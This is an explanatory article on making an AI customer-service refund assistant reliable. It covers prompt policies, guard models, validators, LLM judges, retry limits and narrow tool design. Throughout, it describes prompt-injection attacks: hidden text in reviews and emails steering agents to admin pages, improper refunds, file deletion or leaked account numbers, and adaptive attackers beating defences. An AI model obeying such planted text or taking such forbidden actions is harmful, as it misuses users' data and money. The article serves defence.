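To build a case, one model wrote a request designed to either break or respect a rule. Claude Sonnet 5, which hadn't seen the rule, proposed tool calls in response, and the simulated application ran them. Shang and colleagues kept a case only if checking code returned a definite result and a human reviewer approved a language model's label. Half of the 1,374 episodes in the final tests contain a violation. The episodes are divided into two sets, one with scenarios similar to those in the training data and the other with groups of scenarios absent from it.

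In every violating case, the tool is permitted, but an argument, a record or the circumstances make the call a violation. For example, the assistant may issue refunds, but not the $500 refund it proposes. A list of forbidden tools would therefore catch none of these cases.

Shang and colleagues then compared Claude Sonnet 5 with and without the policy in its prompt. They also tested a guard, a separate model that judges each proposed call before it runs. For the guard they used the much smaller Qwen3-14B, before and after ten rounds of training on newly generated cases. The ranges below cover the two test sets.

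| Set-up | Violating episodes in which a forbidden call ran | Legitimate episodes refused or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 without the policy | 98.5–99.3% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 with the policy | 13.2–14.8% | 8.8–9.2% |
| Guard before training | 17.1–19.6% | 2.0–3.6% |
| Guard after training | 7.9–8.2% | 5.9–7.5% |

Putting the policy in the prompt greatly reduced violations, but they remained common, and about one legitimate request in eleven failed. If these rates applied to a shop with 990 legitimate and 10 improper requests a day, the assistant would stop eight or nine of the improper requests and refuse almost 90 of the legitimate ones. Ordinary requests may well be easier than PolicyGym's, but the example shows why the false alarm rate deserves as much attention as the violation rate.

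Comparing Sonnet with and without the policy is cleaner because the agent is the same. However, the violating cases came from calls that Sonnet 5 had already made without seeing the policy, which largely guaranteed a very high starting rate. The 98% therefore doesn't show how often an uninstructed agent breaks rules in normal use.

The comparison between the prompted agent and the trained guard is harder to interpret. The guard is a different model, runs separately from the agent and was trained on the same ten policy families, and any of these could contribute to the lower violation rate. It also checks a fixed list of calls, whereas the prompted agent can change its plan after reading the policy. Even when the guard allows a legitimate call, the agent might not have finished the task. The guard checked calls from an agent that hadn't been given the policy, so the results don't show how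 well the prompt and guard would work together.

Training alone clearly helped the guard at its normal setting, but part of that gain came from blocking more readily. The guard can also flag a call for verification without blocking it. When Shang and colleagues counted these flags as blocks, violations on the first test set fell to 3.2% for the untrained guard and 3.0% for the trained one, but both blocked far more legitimate episodes (14.6% and 12.5%, respectively). The trained guard was still better on both measures, though by much less than in the table.

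Shang and colleagues did not compare the guard with a complete set of rules in code, although checking code had produced a verdict for every test case. They recommend using such code directly where it exists and has the information it needs before the action is taken. That applies to the shop's $200 limit. A learned guard is more useful for policies that nobody has translated into code.

### Hardened prompts under attack

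Prompt hardening means adding instructions meant to withstand attacks, such as a list of permitted actions and an order to refuse everything else. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, August 2026) reports tests of prompt hardening on a concert-ticket assistant that could fetch web addresses. The hardened prompt listed the permitted addresses, but no code enforced the list. Attackers tried to make the assistant open internal pages meant for administrators.

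Hardening stopped all direct attacks typed into the chat, which had succeeded at least some of the time against five of the seven models. When an attack was hidden in a stored customer review, hardening reduced successes against GPT-oss 120B from five in ten to none but increased successes against Llama 3.3 70B from six in ten to all ten. The hidden attack failed against the other five models with or without hardening.

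The sample is small, with ten trials per model in a single conversation, and the researchers also adapted the hidden text to the hardened prompt, so the hardening itself may not have made Llama worse. But the same model under the same prompt resisted every direct attack and failed against every indirect one. A team that tested its prompt only by typing attacks into the chat would not have found this weakness.

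Leong studied how models decide between conflicting instructions, again with file deletion as the test. Forged notes in the trials claimed the authority to order a deletion. In the October 2026 version of the paper, Leong withdraws the headline claims of an earlier version and releases no data or code. When the system prompt explicitly prohibited deletion, 15 models still attempted it in 132 of 7,500 trials (1.76%), and GPT-4.1-mini, an older model, made 120 of those attempts.

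Despite that low average, a prohibition doesn't always work. One attack on o4-mini succeeded in 96% of trials under a permissive prompt and in 40.5% under a restrictive one. Small changes in other instructions could matter even more. When Leong asked GPT-4.1-mini to check its stored notes before acting, it attempted deletion in 6 of 150 trials with one version of the request. It did so in all 150 with a longer version that ended by telling it to proceed with the user's task.

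Results also varied over time and between servers. GPT-4.1 attempted deletion in 1 of 126 trials on one version of the provider's system and in 16 of 74 on another, although the model name and test condition were the same. The shop therefore has to repeat its prompt tests regularly, even if it has changed nothing itself.

Attackers can also adapt. An automated attacker found a way around Leong's strongest single prompt defence for GPT-4.1-mini in 50 queries, although a similar attacker had not succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 after 900. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported that adaptive attackers defeated most of 12 published defences.

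### When is a prompt enough?

A prompt can make a behaviour more or less likely but can't guarantee it. If the prompt limits refunds to $200 and the model still proposes one of $500, only a control outside the model can stop the payment.

Passing every test doesn't prove that an assistant will always follow its prompt. If it passes 500 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be about 0.6%, since the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. At 1,000 requests a day, that would be about six failures. This estimate holds only for the model version tested and for requests like those in the tests. Newer models may follow prompts more reliably, which would lower the failure rate but not guarantee compliance.

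For low-stakes text, a low failure rate is often good enough for the shop. In McCauley and colleagues' tests, a rule against disparaging a brand held 96.4% of the time when users pushed against it. At that rate, if 50 customers a day tried to make the assistant insult a competitor, about two would succeed. Each would get a rude sentence they had asked for, and the shop might have to apologise. Adding a separate control for every such rule could easily cost more than the failures.

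Text can still be high-stakes. If the assistant tells customers that they have 60 days to request a refund, some will rely on it and the shop may have to pay. Prompts were also less dependable at keeping required facts in a reply. When users pressed models to leave out details that the system prompt required, the models included those details only 68.7% of the time. Replies about prices, deadlines or safety may therefore need a check before the customer sees them.

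The four refund rules belong in the prompt even if code enforces them all. With the $200 limit in its prompt, a model will propose fewer refunds that the code must reject, and it can immediately tell a customer who is owed $260 that a member of staff has to approve the payment.

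## What do validators catch, and what do they miss?

A prompt can make bad refunds less likely, and validators are meant to catch those the model still proposes. Validators range from exact tests of format to review by a second language model. The exact tests are more dependable, but they can check fewer of the things the shop cares about.

| Check | What it compares | Refund error it catches | Refund error it passes |
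|---|---|---|---|
| Form | The call with its schema | "Sixty-four dollars" in a field for numbers | $640 instead of $64 |
| Rules | The values with limits, with each other and with records | $640 for a $64 kettle | The number 64, sent to a payment service that counts in cents |
| Execution | The result of a trial run with the expected result | A refund of 64 cents | The right amount for the wrong item |
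| Support | A statement with the source it cites | A 60-day limit attributed to a policy that says 30 | An accurate quotation from last year's policy |
| LLM judge | Whatever its prompt asks about | A change of mind treated as damage | A persuasive lie about damage |

### Form

Code can check a finished tool call against its schema and reject the call if it doesn't fit. Constrained decoding prevents malformed calls by restricting each token to those the schema allows. For example, when the model reaches the amount in a refund call, it can only write a number.

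1. The model gives the token "6" a probability of 60%, "1" 10%, a quotation mark 25% and a dollar sign 5%.
2. Code works out which tokens could continue a valid call. The quotation mark would start a piece of text and the dollar sign isn't part of a number, so the code sets both to zero. This is called masking.
3. The remaining probabilities add up to 0.70. The code divides each of them by 0.70, which gives "6" about 86% and "1" about 14%.
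4. The software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the call and repeats the process for the next one.

The wrong digit became more likely too. If the right amount is $64, a call for $128 fits the schema just as well.

Masking has some practical drawbacks. It reduced the number of tokens generated per second by 5% to 21% in Verma's tests (*Inference for Reasoning Models*, 2026). Model providers also reject some schemas, and *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026) traces most of the genuine rejections to size limits and unsupported features.

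Output that matches its schema often contains wrong values. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) had 21 models extract data from articles, documents and meeting transcripts, with reasoning turned off where possible. GPT-5.4's output matched the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values were exactly right. The scoring was strict. For example, "United States" counted as an error when the expected answer was "American".

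Verma found a similar gap in tool calls by small open models. With masking, the software could read all of Qwen3-8B's calls, up from 84.5%, but the share with the right function and arguments rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already wrote readable calls every time, and masking left their accuracy at about 55%. Mistral also called a tool in more than half of the cases where no tool was suitable.

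### Do forced formats make answers worse?

Researchers disagree about whether a required format harms the content of an answer, and about whether the request or the masking is to blame.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found in *The Format Tax* that asking a model for a specific format reduced its accuracy more than masking did. They gave six open-weight models (models that anyone can download) problems in maths, science and logic, and asked for answers in formats such as JSON, which most tool calls use. The request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and masking lowered it by another 1.6.

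Verma found the reverse when testing three open-weight models on school-level maths. The effect of asking for JSON ranged from a 5.7-point gain in accuracy to a 3.4-point loss. Masking then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. The choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement, because both studies included Qwen3-8B. Asking it for JSON lowered its accuracy by 7.6 to 9.1 points on Lee and colleagues' three tests but raised it by 4.2 points on Verma's.

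Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Constrained Decoding* that masking does no harm in a fair comparison. Let *P* be the probability that the model writes the correct answer without masking. At each token of that answer, let *Z* be the total probability of the tokens the mask allows, and let *Z*\* be the product of the *Z* values. With masking, the probability of the correct answer is *P*/*Z*\*, which can't be lower than *P* because *Z*\* is at most 1. For example, if the model had a 42% chance of writing the correct refund call and the mask removed tokens only at the amount, where *Z* was 0.70, the chance would rise to 60%. In their experiments with the same prompt and expected format, masked output matched or beat unmasked output.

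The proof requires that the correct answer fit the schema and that the model's reasoning before the answer be the same with and without the mask. The first condition fails if the shop allows only whole dollars and the kettle cost $64.50. A mask that applies from the first token can break the second by stopping the model from working through a problem before it answers. This may be why Llama lost so much in Verma's test, though Verma didn't test that explanation.

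In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) asked a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to write calendar entries in JSON. With prompting alone, all 200 entries matched the schema and 91.5% were correct. When Ray enforced the schema with masking, all 200 still matched, but only 48.0% were correct. In one case, the model wrote 180 for a 30-minute meeting. The drop is surprising because the prompted entries already fitted the schema, so the mask should have had almost nothing to remove. Perhaps it also dictated details that a schema check ignores, such as spacing or field order.

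The sources agree more about the remedy. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting the model reason freely before it wrote the structured answer, and Ray recommends the same order. The problem may be small for teams that use a recent hosted model. Three newer closed models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) lost little or no accuracy with JSON, even with masking. A team can test its own model by running the same few hundred requests with masking on and off.

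### Rules and records

Ordinary code can check whether the values in a well-formed call make sense. A range check rejects refunds of zero or of more than $200. A cross-field check compares values within the call, such as the total and the sum of the items listed. Other checks use the shop's records to confirm that the order exists and includes the kettle, that the customer paid $64 for it, and that it hasn't already been refunded. The code should read the price and delivery date from the database rather than from the model's call, because if the model has misread the date, the check will use the wrong date too.

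Developers can also build some rules into the mask, which Nguyen and colleagues call validity constraints. For example, on a maths test whose answers run from 0 to 999, they masked everything outside that range. This could backfire for a refund limit. Suppose the shop owes a customer $260 and the mask allows amounts only up to 200. If the model writes one digit at a time, it can write 2 and then 6, but the mask removes the 0, and the call proposes a refund of $26. A check on the finished call would have stopped the $260 proposal and passed it to staff.

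Exact rules also reject some good outputs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the automatic checkers that developers use in training. Rule-based checkers of maths answers almost never accepted a wrong answer, but on average they rejected 7% to 14% of right ones, sometimes because the same number was written as "1/2" in one text and "0.5" in the other. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. The shop's validator could similarly reject a valid order number if the customer types 07310 and the database stores it as 7310.

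Code also has to handle checks that give no clear answer. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) withdraws an earlier finding that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers led to nothing. The new audit never counts an unanswered query as evidence that a source doesn't exist. *DIASENTINEL* (2026), on a medical screening system, describes the opposite mistake. An LLM-based check missed four of 20 unsupported claims, three of them because it returned "uncertain" and the code treated that as a pass. A validator therefore needs a third result besides pass and fail, and the shop has to decide how to handle it. For a refund, it could query the database again and then ask staff.

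### Running the output

Some errors show up only when a program runs the output. The shop can run a proposed refund on a test copy of its payment system and compare the balances before and after. If the payment service counts in cents, the call to refund 64 passes every rule written for dollars, but the test run refunds only 64 cents.

Model-written code is usually validated with tests, which catch only the mistakes their writers anticipated. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming tasks, in which an automated attacker repeatedly revised its code. On 28.5% of the sampled tasks, it found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

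A symbolic checker applies formal rules to every step of a proof or plan, so it doesn't rely on a sample of test cases. But people still have to give it the right statement to prove. Gupta and Joshi point out that the proof checker Lean can certify a formal statement without establishing that it expresses the intended problem.

The shop might ask a model to write its validators. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested 19 models on this task, and GPT-6 Astra ranked first. Every model's validators were better at rejecting bad solutions (79.2% to 96.3%) than at accepting good ones (21.1% to 70.2%). On tasks that check a system's final state, GPT-5.6 Sol's validators let no attacks through but accepted only 23.0% of valid solutions. Testing such a validator only on bad refunds would not reveal that it also rejects most valid ones.

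### Does the source back the claim?

The checks so far mostly concern refunds, but the assistant also makes statements to customers. Suppose it writes that customers have 60 days to return an item and cites section 2 of the refund policy. Section 2 exists and is about returns, but the limit it sets is 30 days. A validator that checks only whether the cited section exists or is on the right topic will accept this statement.

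Such errors remain common even when the model has the source in front of it. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a leaderboard on which the company Vectara ranks models by how faithfully they summarise a document. In October 2026, the latest models of four big developers, including OpenAI and Google, hallucinated at rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. Answers that cite sources from the web are harder to get right:

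- In 2025, Wu and colleagues found that for seven models, 50% to 90% of responses were not fully supported by their cited sources, according to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026). For GPT-4o with web search, now an old model, about 30% of individual statements lacked support.
- *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search.
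- *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined biomedical citations by three newer models. Two LLM judges, which read only titles and abstracts, found that 15.9% and 10.6% of the real papers cited didn't support the claim.

These figures aren't a trend, because the tasks and scoring differ.

Looking up a source in a database is a better way to check that it exists than asking a model. In *GhostCite* (2026), 13 models judged whether references were genuine and were right only 38% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing. Checking whether a source supports a claim usually does require a model to read both. The usual method is to split a reply into separate claims, find the cited passage for each and have a model judge whether the passage supports the claim.

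How well validators work depends heavily on the claims they check. In *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), six of seven models were more than 90% accurate at checking legal claims against a full court decision, but they could still miss claims that the decision never mentions. GLM-4.7 wrongly reported support for 9.55% of such claims, compared with 1.18% of claims that the decision contradicted. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) found that eight judges had F1 scores between 0.65 and 0.75 on a deliberately difficult set of web citations. F1 combines the share of accepted claims that should be accepted with the share of claims that should be accepted that the judge does accept. A perfect judge scores 1.

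The step that splits text into claims can also fail. *GANDR* (2026) compared a legal citation checker with two law-trained annotators and found that it flagged 87.5% of the claims they considered doubtful. However, the annotators saw only the claims the tool had extracted, so the figure leaves out any it dropped. A checker that looks only at the nearest citation can also raise false alarms. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that many claims were supported by a different source cited in the same answer.

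The shop can avoid part of this problem by having code insert the 30-day limit from a settings file whenever a reply mentions refund deadlines. Then nobody has to check whether the model copied the number correctly.

### What LLM judges get wrong

An LLM judge can assess things that no rule covers, and it is the easiest validator to set up because a developer only has to write a prompt. However, its verdicts are less reliable than those of other validators.

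LLM judges tend to accept answers they should reject. On one maths test that Gupta and Joshi report, an LLM judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. Some judges instead reject too many right answers, so the shop has to measure both error rates on its own cases.

Judges can also respond to how an answer looks. Gupta and Joshi describe older models that approved answers consisting of a single colon or a stock opening phrase. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) found that a small checker sometimes mistook shared words for support and confused negations and dates. According to *When Verification Fails* (2026), models often check the most prominent part of a claim and accept the whole claim if that part holds. A judge with this bias might confirm that the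 customer bought a kettle and that kettles can crack, but miss that this customer never mentioned damage.

A validator's accuracy also depends on how hard the case is. In *As Expected?* (2026), Qwen3.6-Flash judged whether an agent's steps had worked as planned. It was right in 87% of the easy cases and 65% of the hard ones. Better models may also make errors that are harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the share of wrong answers that a judge caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing them became stronger. A miss rate measured on last year's assistant may therefore be too low for this year's.

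A second judge adds less protection if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Because a judge is also a language model, text hidden in an email can influence it as well as the assistant.

### An exact checker and a judge on the same task

*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) compared the two kinds of validator directly. The researchers tested GPT-4 on 100 problems from Blocksworld, a simple planning task in which a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks. GPT-4's first plan was valid in 40 cases. In one set-up, a symbolic validator called VAL checked each plan against the rules and the goal, and GPT-4 revised the plan if VAL found an error. After at most 15 rounds, 88 plans were valid. When GPT-4 judged its own plans instead, only 55 of the final plans were valid.

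When GPT-4 judged 100 plans, it rejected only one of the 55 valid ones but accepted 38 of the 45 invalid ones. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, use these figures to ask whether such a check is worthwhile. By their count, it would prevent seven invalid plans from running, but would require 100 checks and reject one valid plan.

The miss rate of 38 in 45 (84%) probably overstates how often GPT-4 accepted a typical bad plan. The loop stopped as soon as GPT-4 approved a plan, so the final set consists mostly of plans it had approved. A follow-up, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024), reports that the judge accepted only 64 of 345 invalid Blocksworld plans (19%).

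GPT-4 is also an old model. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave newer models 45 much harder Blocksworld tasks, with up to 477 blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 and GPT-5 solved 21, while the best conventional planning program solved 29. The researchers still ran every plan through VAL and discarded the invalid ones.

Model judges have also improved. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) tested models as judges of plans from PlanBench, whose Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks. GPT-5 was right 99.6% of the time and GPT-4o 80.4%. When GPT-5 instead translated each plan into a formal description for an exact checker, 6.9% of the cases gave no result, and accuracy on the rest was 95.9% because some of the translations were wrong.

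On short plans, at least, judges now perform nearly as well as exact checkers. But neither study repeats the 2023 loop, so they don't show how often a current judge would approve a bad plan after several revisions.

### Check, feedback, retry

In such a loop, a validator checks the model's proposal, and if the check fails, code adds the reason to the input and runs the model again. This works well for clear errors. If a refund call has text in the amount field, adding the message "amount must be a number" will usually fix it. Retries can't help with an error that the validator doesn't detect, such as Ray's 180-minute meeting.

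Repeated repair also tends to stop helping. *VERITYGATE* (2026) used code to check model-written explanations against the records behind them. One round of repair reduced citations to nonexistent records from six to four for GPT-4o mini and from one to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet made 985 errors in 150 explanations on a harder rule about which kind of record each kind of claim must cite. One round of repair reduced these to 841, and a second made no further difference.

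Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, list retrying without a limit among the ways an agent's working loop can fail. Unlimited retries waste time and money, and with an imperfect validator they also let more errors through. Suppose a customer has simply changed their mind, so that every refund proposal is wrong, and the validator wrongly approves 5% of such proposals. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* proposals gets through is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 5% for one proposal, 14% for three and 40% for ten. Real attempts aren't independent, and feedback can make matters worse. For example, if the validator objects that a proposal mentions no damage, the model may add a false claim of damage to the next one.

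The effect is strongest on difficult requests. Let *e* be the share of proposals that are wrong, *m* the validator's miss rate and *f* its false alarm rate. If the model keeps trying until something passes, the share of accepted proposals that are wrong is

*em* / [*em* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)].

Suppose a validator passes 20% of wrong proposals and rejects 5% of correct ones, and the system retries until a proposal passes. For easy requests, where one proposal in ten is wrong, about 2% of the approved proposals will be wrong. For hard requests, where nine in ten are wrong, the figure is about 65%. Without retries, the validator would have stopped nearly three-quarters of the hard proposals, and staff could have looked at them. The Blocksworld loop shows the same effect, since 38 of the 92 plans that GPT-4 finally approved were invalid.

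The shop could reasonably start with a limit of two or three attempts before handing over to staff. It should also log every attempt, because a request that passed on the third try is a better candidate for review than one that passed on the first.

### When does a check pay for itself?

A check is worthwhile if the losses it prevents exceed its costs. Let *L* be the loss from a wrong action that goes ahead, *A* the cost of a false alarm and *k* the cost of running the check once. Per proposal, the check pays for itself when

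*e*(1 − *m*)*L* > (1 − *e*)*fA* + *k*.

Suppose 2% of the shop's refund proposals are wrong and each wrong one costs $64. A judge misses 20% of the wrong proposals and mistakenly stops 3% of the good ones. Each false alarm costs $4 in staff time, and each check costs one cent to run. On average, the judge prevents $1.02 of losses per proposal and costs about 13 cents. If a better model reduces the error rate to 0.1%, the judge prevents only about 5 cents of losses per proposal and still costs about 13 cents. It breaks even at an error rate of roughly 0.25%. A database comparison that costs almost nothing and rarely gives a false alarm is worth keeping at far lower error rates.

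For GPT-4 as a Blocksworld judge, the condition for every 100 plans is 7*L* > *A* + 100*k*. Whether that holds depends on the consequences of an invalid plan, which might be a wasted minute or a damaged robot.

The formula gives a reliable estimate only if its inputs are accurate. Samani and Atkeson advise measuring the error rate on the model's original outputs, before anything revises them. In Blocksworld, that means using GPT-4's 40 valid first plans rather than the 88 that GPT-4 and VAL produced together. The rates also hold only for requests like those in the test. An attacker who has found a gap in the judge can raise both the error rate and the miss rate. An average loss of $64 is also of little use to the shop if one error in a thousand could cost it $50,000.

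Samani and Atkeson treat checking as one of several ways to adjust how much a system relies on a model. The system can also give the task to another source, combine the model's answer with other information, ask the model less often, abandon an answer partway through or limit the model's options. All of these require something else to rely on. The system can also rely on the model more as evidence builds up in its favour, so a shop whose assistant has a good record might run an expensive check on only some refunds. They recommend still checking a random sample, because a shop that stops checking won't notice if the model gets worse.

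### Valid, but for the wrong order

Even a perfect validator checks only the property that someone has encoded in it. Suppose a customer ordered the same $64 kettle twice, once for themselves and once as a gift, and the gift arrived cracked. The model proposes a refund on the other order. The call fits the schema, the amount matches the price, both deliveries were within 30 days and a trial run moves exactly $64. The customer owns both orders, so an entitlement check passes too. The customer gets the right amount, but the shop's records now show the wrong kettle as refunded. If that kettle breaks next week, the code will reject a legitimate claim.

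To catch this, the shop has to check that the refund is for the order in the complaint. Code can compare order numbers if the customer gave one. Otherwise a judge can look for clues in the message, or the assistant can ask which kettle arrived cracked.

The new check also needs the right evidence. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a verifier that got all 42 of its test cases right but failed in use, because the model it was checking had given it the wrong sub-problems. The shop would repeat this mistake if it gave its judge only the assistant's summary, "customer reports a crack in the kettle from order 7311", when the customer's message was about order 7310.

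## How can the design of tools prevent errors and limit damage?

A validator can reject a refund of $640 for a $64 kettle, but if the refund tool has no field for the amount, the model can't propose $640 at all. Tools can also handle tasks that models do unreliably, such as recalling prices and doing arithmetic.

### Looking up and calculating instead of recalling

Suppose the kettle's list price was $80 and the customer bought it at a 20% discount. A model working from memory could get the price, the discount or the multiplication wrong. A look-up in the order database supplies the price and discount, and a calculator then returns $64 every time. For written policies, developers use retrieval, in which software searches a set of documents and adds the best matches to the model's input. The assistant can then read the shop's 30-day refund limit rather than recall another shop's limit from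 its training.

These tools can return wrong results if the request or the underlying data is wrong. If the model wrongly enters 80 × 0.2, the calculator still returns $16. A search may find last year's refund policy. The model can also misread a correct record, for instance by counting the 30 days from the order date instead of the delivery date when the record gives both. Wrong requests were common in Verma's tests of tool calls, but those tests used small open models and are weak evidence of how often a much stronger model would make such errors.

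Some look-ups return the wrong data without any warning. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested multi-agent systems on maintenance questions about industrial equipment. When an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or period, it sometimes returned data for a similar one, and the program that had requested the data continued without detecting the error. A shop's look-up tool would make the same mistake if it returned a customer's latest order whenever it couldn't find the one requested. The tool should instead report that no such order exists, and it should include the order number and the date of the data in every result so that code can compare them with the request.

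For a refund, the model can just name the order and let code look up the price and calculate the amount.

### What a narrow tool rules out

Suppose the shop's payment service pays every refund it finds in a database table. The shop could then give the assistant a general tool that runs any database command, or a refund tool with more or fewer fields.

| Error | `run_sql(command)` | `issue_refund(order_id, amount, account)` | `issue_refund(order_id, reason)` |
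|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting all orders | Possible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Paying $640 for a $64 kettle | Possible | Possible | Impossible, because code looks up the price paid |
| Paying into an attacker's account | Possible | Possible | Impossible, because code uses the original payment method |
| Refunding the wrong order | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Believing a false claim of damage | Possible | Possible | Possible |

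These errors are impossible only if the tool's code and the shop's records are correct. The narrowest tool also makes attacks less rewarding. If a hidden line in an email leads the model to refund another customer's order, the money goes to that customer's card, so the attacker gains nothing, although the shop still loses $64.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison for an assistant that organises files. With full access to a command line, the assistant could run harmful code after reading a hostile file, or delete many files by mistake. A fixed set of safe commands prevents this, but somebody has to write the commands, and the assistant loses most of its ability to handle loosely worded requests. Allowing only the commands for finding and moving files is still unsafe, because an injection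 could lead the assistant to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

A team therefore has to consider its tools together. The Frontier Model Forum describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. One proposed rule is never to give an agent all three. The refund assistant has all three because it reads order records, reads customers' emails and sends replies. The shop can limit external communication by letting the reply tool send only to the email address on the order.

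Narrow tools also exclude some legitimate requests. If a customer orders a kettle and a toaster together and only the kettle arrives cracked, `issue_refund(order_id, reason)` still refunds both. The shop can add a field for the item and have code reject any item that isn't in the order. It might then add a field for partial refunds, to compensate customers for scratches. Each new field lets the tool handle more requests, but it is also another value the model can get wrong.

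### Arguments with few possible values

A typed argument accepts only a certain kind of value, such as a whole number or one item from a list. For example, a refund tool could require the reason to be "damaged", "missing", "wrong item", "late" or "other" instead of accepting free text. The list makes errors easier to catch and leaves almost no room for hostile text to pass from one model to the next. A field with *k* possible values carries at most log₂ *k* bits of information, which is 1 bit for a yes-or-no answer and about 2.3 bits for the five reasons. A string of 30 lower-case letters and underscores can carry about 143 bits, which is enough for a short instruction.

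Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest letting a coding agent see outside documentation only as a strictly formatted list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a commentary with the same title as their paper, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) doubts that this is safe, because an attacker could write an instruction as a function name. If the shop wants a free-text description of the damage, its code can save the text for staff and keep it away from any model that has access to tools.

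### Read-only access, dry runs and sandboxes

The look-up tool should use a read-only database account so that a mistaken look-up can't alter an order. It is sensible to give every tool read-only access by default, and write access only where a task requires it.

Some tools that seem only to read can also send data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that knows its user's account number and can fetch web pages. It reads an email with a hidden instruction to add the account number to an address on the attacker's site and fetch that address. The request itself sends the number to the attacker, whatever the page contains.

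In a dry run, a tool reports what it would do without doing it. For example, the refund tool could return "$64 to the card used for order 7310", which code can compare with the complaint before any money moves. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a longer dry run in an agent called Randori. The model writes a program for the task and repairs it using tools with artificial data. The program gets access to the real tools only once it works. This practice phase is meant to prevent the program from failing halfway through a live run and possibly repeating its earlier actions on the next attempt. It doesn't reveal violations of the rules on how data may move, so those appear only in the live run.

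A sandbox restricts the files, programs and network connections that a tool can reach. It is most useful when a model writes code. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that queries a company's databases and writes Python to analyse the results. They argue that a sandbox can keep harmful code away from the company's other systems without making the assistant less useful, but that private data can still leak through the charts and answers the assistant is supposed to produce. Tallam and Miller (2025) also warn in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that an injection can send private data by email if the sandbox permits outgoing mail. A refund assistant that runs no code of its own gains more from a narrow refund tool than from a sandbox.

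### Limits on the total, and paying only once

The $200 limit on each refund doesn't limit the total. An attacker who obtains one improper refund can try the same method again. If honest refunds usually come to $1,500 a day, the shop's code could stop automatic refunds at $3,000 and send the rest to staff. That caps the daily loss, although an attacker could deliberately use up the limit and leave honest customers waiting. A lower limit for each customer makes this harder. The code should subtract each refund from the remaining daily limit before paying it, because two refunds processed at the same moment could otherwise both use the last $200.

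An application can pay twice if it retries a payment after a time-out, even without an attacker. An idempotency key prevents this by making the payment idempotent, which means that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once.

1. The shop's code accepts a proposed refund, creates a unique key for it and saves both.
2. The code sends the refund and the key to the payment service, which records the key, pays $64 and stores the result under that key.
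3. The confirmation doesn't arrive in time, so the code sends the same refund with the same key.
4. The payment service finds the key and returns the stored result without paying again.

The code has to create one key per refund and reuse it for every attempt, because a new key each time would allow duplicate refunds. The model shouldn't supply the key, because it might write a different one on a second run. The payment service also needs to reserve the key before it pays, or two attempts arriving together could both succeed. If an old key arrives with a different amount, the service should report an error.

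An idempotency key doesn't prevent a second refund if the customer complains about the same kettle again next week, because the code will treat the request as a new refund and create a new key. To prevent this, the shop also needs a rule that it refunds each item only once.

### Six patterns for handling hostile text

Narrow tools limit what each call can do, but hostile text may still influence which calls the model makes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns that reduce this influence. Their guiding principle is that once a model has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

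| Pattern | Data flow | What an injection can still alter |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model translates a request into one of several fixed actions. Results go to the user and never return to the model. | Which of the fixed actions runs, if the injection is in the request |
| Plan then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads outside text. Results can fill in later arguments but can't add calls. | The arguments, such as the body of a planned email |
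| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted value, such as yes or no. Code or another model combines the values. | The value for the document that contains the injection |
| Dual LLM | A privileged model plans and calls tools but never sees outside text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Ordinary code passes its answers to the tools. | The quarantined model's answers |
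| Code then execute | The model writes a whole program before it reads outside text. The program calls tools and quarantined models. | Values in the program, and which of its branches run |
| Context minimisation | The model turns a request into a query. Code deletes the request before a model writes the reply. | The query, and any part of the request that survives in the results |

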